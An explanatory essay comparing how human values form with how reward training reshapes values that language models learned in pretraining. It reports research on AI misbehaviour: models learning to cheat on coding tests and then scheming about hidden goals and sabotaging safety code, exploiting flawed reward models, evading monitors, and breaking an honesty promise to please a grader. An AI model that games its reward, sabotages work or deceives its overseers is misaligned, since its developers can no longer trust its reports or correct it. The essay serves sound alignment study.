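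An attitude can be stable without being resistant to change. A woman of 50 may have had the same husband, job and newspaper for 20 years, so her views could stay the same because nothing challenges them. Most of the women who attended Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s came from wealthy conservative families and became more liberal under the influence of their teachers and fellow students. Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Theodore Newcomb (1991) found that they were still unusually liberal about 50 years later. But college may not have fixed their politics, because an earlier follow-up had found that those who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends. Their early values had helped them choose surroundings that kept rewarding those values.

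### Adults who do change

Many adults change their values when the society around them changes. Dawn Baunach (2011) found that American support for gay marriage grew between 1988 and 2006 mainly because people changed their minds, and less because younger generations replaced older ones. Most people had presumably grown up with a firm view on this moral question.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) deliberately produced a smaller change in an experiment. Canvassers in Miami talked with voters for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when they were judged for being different. Afterward, these voters were less prejudiced against transgender people than a comparison group who had talked about recycling, and the difference was still there three months later. That is a long time for the effect of one conversation to last, but not long enough to show that the change was permanent.

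Altered reward can also affect people late in life. Most of the Parkinson's patients who began to gamble while taking dopamine agonists were well past the age at which political attitudes settle, and decades of not gambling did little to protect them.

In the formula, α for values seems to be lower in adulthood than in youth, but still well above zero. The human evidence suggests that early values usually last, partly because people arrange their lives around them, but that a new environment or a changed reward can still shift them.

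### The order of training

Even if human values did become fixed early, that would be little evidence about whether pretrained values resist reward. A person's reward system runs from birth, so whatever has become fixed at 20 is a product of both reward and prediction. A person with values like a base model's would be someone who had learned about the world for 20 years without reward and then started to feel pleasure and pain, and no such person exists.

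Artificial networks allow a comparison that wasn't possible in the Romanian studies. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto (2019) trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures for part of their training and on sharp ones for the rest. When the blurring lasted too long at the start, the networks never fully recovered, even with plenty of further training. The researchers also blurred the pictures for the same length of time at different stages, and early blurring did the most harm, which shows that the networks had a sensitive period even though they have no biological clock.

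The sensitive period applied to only some of what the networks learned. Networks that were instead trained at first with upside-down pictures or swapped labels recovered once the pictures or labels were corrected. Early training had lasting effects on how well a network could pick out basic visual features, but not on which label it attached to them. If values are more like labels on concepts, as in Byrnes's account of the girl and the spider, later training may be able to reassign them quite easily. The comparison is loose, since these networks were small and had nothing resembling values.

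Tests on language models give mixed results about whether it helps to teach values early. Tomasz Korbak and others (2023) marked pretraining text as good or bad using an automatic scorer, such as one that detected offensive language. Small models trained on the marked text throughout pretraining produced much less bad text than models that had ordinary pretraining and got the marks only near the end. This suggests that preventing a bad habit works better than trying to unlearn it later. However, the first group also trained on far more marked text, which may explain its advantage.

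Tice and colleagues also varied when models were trained on stories about well-behaved AIs. Some models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of stories spread throughout the training of the base model. Others were trained on only about 500 million, either during roughly the last tenth of that training or in a short extra stage after it. The late stories had a larger effect on the base models, despite being fewer. After identical post-training, models trained on the stories throughout chose the unsafe action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in the extra stage.

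So starting early added little. The most recent text seems to affect a base model most, as one would expect if new training overwrites old. The results for the stories about badly behaved AIs fit this pattern. Their bad influence lasted through post-training when a model read them late, but not when it read them throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure might make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. Kenneth Li and others (2025) had found something similar with offensive text. Training on it gave models a clearer internal concept of offensiveness, which developers could then suppress.

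None of these models was trained on the stories first and then only on ordinary text, so the experiment can't show how quickly an early influence fades. It also doesn't compare equal quantities of the stories at different times. It does show that developers can get most of the benefit without putting good examples in at the start.

The good behaviour survived further training on harmless material. But training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, and the stories about well-behaved AIs did not prevent this. Jiaming Ji and others (2025) found that models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs what post-training taught them. This tendency was stronger in models with more pretraining data, so the cause may be the amount of pretraining more than the fact that it came first.

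The available experiments suggest that pretrained dispositions can survive later training that is unrelated to them or consistent with them. But the experiments give little reason to think that learning a disposition early is enough to protect it from a conflicting reward.

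## How reward training of language models differs from the human case

A reward can weaken a language model's pretrained values only if it favours something other than those values, so it matters what is rewarded. Human drives reward food, rest, company and the good opinion of others, and the people who wrote the pretraining text had those drives. Developers, by contrast, can reward a language model for anything they know how to score.

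### What a designer can choose to reward

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem into three kinds. The first is whatever a learner needs to become intelligent at all. His main candidate is curiosity, perhaps along with a tendency to attend to people and speech. A system that knows nothing needs a drive to explore, although later it will look for information because information is useful. The second is everything else in an ordinary person's steering subsystem, from hunger and disgust to the social drives behind sympathy, guilt and loyalty. The third is anything else a designer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a particular bank account's balance.

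Byrnes doesn't think intelligence requires the usual social drives, because he has known sociopaths who lacked some of them but still understood science and carried out elaborate plans. A developer could therefore leave these drives out and still get a capable system. Byrnes expects this to happen by default, since nobody knows how the brain's social drives work, while a reward based on a bank balance is easy to program.

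The same learning system could then end up with very different values. Suppose two copies of it grow up in the same town, one with human drives and the other with the bank-balance reward. Both learn what a promise is. The copy with human drives learns that breaking a promise disappoints a friend, which its social drives make unpleasant. For the other copy, breaking a promise is bad only if it costs money. They may behave similarly at first, because honest work is an easy way to raise a bank balance. But once the second copy can hack into the bank, its reward does not penalize doing so.

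Byrnes describes a future AI that gets all its motives from reward, as the brain does in his theory. Current language models, by contrast, don't need curiosity to find information during pretraining, because pretraining supplies the text. A base model behaves in many of the ways that social drives make people behave, without having those drives, because its predictions are also its behaviour. When developers then train it with a reward they have designed, they are changing a system that already imitates people fairly well.

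The rewards that developers use vary in how much they resemble human drives. Raters' choices most resemble a social drive, because they depend on what pleases someone. Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic (2022) wrote down a list of principles and had a language model judge which of two answers followed them better. The reward from a program that checks proofs or runs tests on code is entirely invented.

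A maths checker doesn't score kindness, so it puts no direct pressure on any habits of kindness that came from pretraining. Human drives affect much more behaviour, because most of what people do affects their comfort or reputation. But if honesty lowers the score, nothing in a maths checker's reward offsets that, whereas a person who cheats may at least feel bad. What the reward measures can therefore strengthen or weaken the claim that pretrained values survive.

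Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI did this with traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and reports that the benefits extended well beyond the training situations. That broad effect is good news for safety, but it counts against the idea that pretraining influences a model's conduct far more than reward does.

### Selecting among pretrained behaviours

A common view is that pretraining supplies the possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a precise version of this view with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

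The researchers marked each pairing of a prompt and an answer as having or lacking some trait. The trait itself earned no reward, but the researchers could vary how common it was among the high-quality answers, which did. They then trained small language models and measured how often the trait appeared. It spread when it was correlated with reward and declined when it was correlated with failure, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that none of the answers had couldn't spread.

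The earlier formula for reward with a penalty for drifting shows why. Let p be the share of answers with the trait, and let r_with and r_without be the average rewards of answers with and without it. As the weight on reward, β, increases, the share changes at the rate

dp/dβ = p(1 − p)(r_with − r_without)

If no answers have the trait (p = 0), training does not make it more common, however large the difference in reward. For the same difference, a trait in half of the answers gains percentage points about 250 times faster than a trait in one answer in a thousand.

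Reward training can strengthen good values that a model learned in pretraining. If careful, correct answers in human text tend to come from conscientious writers, rewarding correctness could also make the model more conscientious. But it could make the model more ruthless if ruthless answers solve more problems. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that rewarding outcomes will tend to strengthen reasoning focused on achieving outcomes, and that a model's character can drift as a result.

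Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how much of a model's earlier ability survives reward training. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions, and trained dozens of versions of it, with different settings, in mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Some versions learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers then tested the versions on unrelated tasks such as general knowledge and programming.

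At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained with reward had forgotten much less than models trained by imitation. Reward training hardly changed scores on the old tasks, while imitation lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original's. The measure was the KL divergence

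KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the original and new probabilities of answer y. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network.

Reinforcement learning moved the models less than imitation did because they learned from answers they had written themselves. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. It stayed about as close to the original as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on correct and incorrect answers from other sources moved the model further, as imitation did.

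Suppose a model solves a problem honestly 24% of the time, fools the checker 1% of the time and fails the other 75%. The checker rewards honest solutions and successful tricks equally. Removing the failures and rescaling the rest gives a model that is honest 96% of the time and cheats 4% of the time, so the ratio is still 24 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a pass-or-fail reward leads to the model with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those that always succeed. This KL is the earlier measure with π and π₀ swapped. The example is about the best case for the claim, because the model became far more successful while keeping its pretrained ratio of honesty to cheating.

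The result is much worse if the honest solutions stop passing, perhaps because the tests contain a mistake. The closest model that always succeeds then cheats every time. This model is further from the original by the swapped measure, at log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits instead of log₂(4) = 2, but reinforcement learning still moves the original towards it. A preference for small changes protects a pretrained value only if some rewarded behaviour is compatible with that value.

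The old tasks also mostly measured knowledge and skill. A Parkinson's patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist could do as well as before on tests of general knowledge. So the experiment is good evidence that reward training leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, but much weaker evidence about how the model will use that knowledge.

In practice, chance can also upset the original balance. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early can determine what it finally learns. Zhong (2026) produced an extreme example in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, using a 2-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. This rating was the reward.

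Zhong trained a model on its own ratings of its answers 60 times, using two wordings of the request for a rating. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One version became a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another learned to call its own answer "a full Band 10/10". The original model always denied having feelings, but many of the trained models claimed to have them, though many of those would say yes to almost any question. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a reward that the model makes up as it goes is unusually unstable. Still, training produced different characters from the same pretrained model.

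### How long reward lasts and how far it can move a model

A person's drives keep supplying rewards until death, while developers eventually stop training a model and release it. Its weights usually stay the same after that, so reward can no longer change a pretrained value that survived reinforcement learning. On its face, this difference favours the claim.

Reinforcement learning may last only weeks, but it can give a model a great deal of experience. Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) gives figures for a model called Beam. Its developers pretrained it on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then did reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. A person who made one attempt a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 285 years to match that.

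Beam's reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as many chip-weeks as its pretraining, and Lambert says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power. Much of that power goes into generating attempts, and each result still carries little information. Even so, the third step of the claim relies on reinforcement learning being a small addition at the end, which is no longer a safe assumption.

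Pretraining is also becoming harder to separate from later training. Lambert describes a middle stage in which developers train models on worked reasoning to prepare them for reward training, and doubts that base models with hardly any of this reasoning still exist. When the worked examples come from an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, reward has partly shaped the new model's dispositions before its own reward training begins.

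Developers can also use the penalty for drifting mentioned earlier. They then maximize

average reward − KL(π‖π_start) / β

where π_start is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. With a small β, even a modest change is costly. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the ideal solution changes the odds between any two answers by at most a factor of e^β. Say one answer in a thousand is dishonest, and dishonesty earns 1 while everything else earns 0. With β at 2, dishonest answers rise to only about 0.7%. With β at 20, almost every answer becomes dishonest.

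The brain has no known counterpart to this penalty. Nothing compares a 40-year-old with a stored copy of the same person at 18 and penalizes the difference. Friends and habits may limit how much people change, but they change too. A strong penalty therefore makes a language model's starting values more likely to survive reward training than the human case would suggest.

Developers don't always penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. DAPO, a method for training reasoning models that Qiying Yu and others published in 2025, drops this penalty because such models are supposed to end up far from where they began. Where the penalty is used, it keeps the model close to what it was when reinforcement learning started, so if fine-tuning has already replaced a pretrained value, the penalty preserves the replacement.

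### Learning to cheat

Many human drives weaken once satisfied, and they compete with one another. Someone who loves cake may also want to stay healthy or leave a slice for a friend. A language model is often trained over millions of attempts to raise a single score, and no level of that score counts as enough.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023) studied what happens when a language model is trained extensively to raise an imperfect score. They used a large reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models to reproduce its judgements. When they trained language models to score well on a small reward model, the scores from that model kept rising, but those from the large model rose at first and then fell. The small model's mistakes mattered little early in training, but the language model became better at exploiting them as training continued.

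A model that finds a mistake in its reward may learn more than how to exploit it. Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that means success. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew allowed this kind of cheating.

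Around the time the model learned to cheat, several other kinds of misbehaviour increased sharply, though the researchers hadn't rewarded any of them. When simply asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately about hiding hostile goals in about half of its responses. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks.

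The researchers then changed only the instructions during training, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

A plausible explanation is that pretraining had linked cheating with a certain sort of character. In human writing, someone who secretly breaks the rules is more likely than average to lie and sabotage as well, so rewarding the cheating would have strengthened those other traits too. Someone who cheats with permission is just following instructions. If that's right, pretraining greatly influenced what the model became, and the associations it creates can broaden the effects of a narrow reward as well as limit them.

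The researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. Byrnes expects rewards for solving hard problems to favour treacherous behaviour more generally. He writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that fixing faulty tests should reduce this side effect, but he doesn't know whether anything can eliminate it.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, then delete those weights after training. In small models, this also removed some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. A parent can't delete the part of a child's brain that learned from getting away with a lie,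 so only an artificial learner could have this protection.

### Learning what the grader wants

People learn early to please their parents and teachers, but they have no direct way to find out what their hypothalamus rewards. A language model may have learned a lot about its grader (the program or model that scores it) from text about how developers train AI. Sometimes the grading program is in a file that the model can open.

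We can't tell from a model's good behaviour in training whether it is trying to please its grader or to do what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these motives apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one behaviour and the developers wanted the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped the two. The more the copies did what their documents said the grader rewarded, the more the model was seeking reward.

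The test had to set the grader against someone else, because in early tests that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences directly in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test and behave accordingly. To check the method, they trained models to please the grader, the users or the developers. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model served.

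They applied it to checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a reinforcement learning run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
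|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task completed multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the earlier checkpoint and about 68 at the later one. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, while their preferences among users, developers and European law changed comparatively little.

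Both checkpoints had the same pretraining, so more reward training is the obvious explanation for the difference. The later checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so its honesty had apparently come to depend on what it thought the grader valued. A value like this can seem to have survived reinforcement learning as long as the grader rewards it.

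The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that reward training doesn't always produce reward seeking. The o3 checkpoints also hadn't had the safety training that a released model gets.

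One possible reason for the difference is the variety of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, presents a mathematical framework for breaking down a change in how common a trait is into the pressures that caused it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many different tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

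Suppose a model can succeed at a task through either a habit that works only on that task or a general strategy of pleasing the grader. The general strategy starts out 10,000 times less likely than the habit, and each successful update multiplies the odds of whatever worked by 1.01. If all 1,000 updates come from one task, both gain equally and the habit remains 10,000 times more likely. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own habit gains from only ten updates, while the general strategy can gain from all 1,000. The general strategy then grows 1.01^990 ≈ 19,000 times more than any one habit, which makes it almost twice as likely.

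These numbers are made up, and they assume that the strategies work equally well and that learning transfers perfectly between tasks. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its own toy model, where a reward-seeking strategy can start out rarer and still win if training is more diverse. The strategy's starting probability and the diversity it needs to win roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold drop in that probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

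A human life is at least as varied as any training run, yet people don't usually make activating their own reward circuits their main goal. One reason may be that a child has no concept of those circuits, so reward can't strengthen a desire to activate them. People do learn to seek money and approval, which are useful almost everywhere and easy to recognize. A pretrained model can have the concept of a grader before its first reward. In this respect, its greater prior knowledge makes its pretrained values less safe, because reinforcement learning can select for aiming at a high grade, a strategy unavailable to a newborn.

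### Brains and language models compared

The last column gives each feature's effect on the claim that a language model's pretrained values will outweigh the reward that follows.

| Feature | Brains | Language models | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the reward | Many innate drives, some of them social | Raters' choices, written principles and task success | Helps if the reward is indifferent to a value, hurts if the value lowers the score |
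| Link from prediction to behaviour | Indirect, mostly through motives | Direct in a base model | Helps, because the model behaves in human ways before any reward |
| Order | Reward and prediction operate together from birth | Most reward comes after pretraining | Hurts if later training overwrites earlier training |
| Duration | A whole life | Usually weeks, but sometimes over 100 million attempts | Helps because reward stops, though less as the phase grows |
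| Penalty for drifting | None known | Optional, and sometimes absent | Helps if it is strong and the starting model still has the pretrained values |
| Strength of optimization | Drives compete, and many weaken when satisfied | Often one score, which never fills up | Hurts when the score contains mistakes |
| Knowledge of the grader | Innate reward circuits are hidden, though people learn what pleases others | Pretraining can supply the concept of a grader, and the grading code may be readable | Hurts, because apparent values may depend on what the grader rewards |
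| Control over learning | Very limited | Developers can change the instructions or remove weights that learned from cheating | Helps if developers detect the problem |
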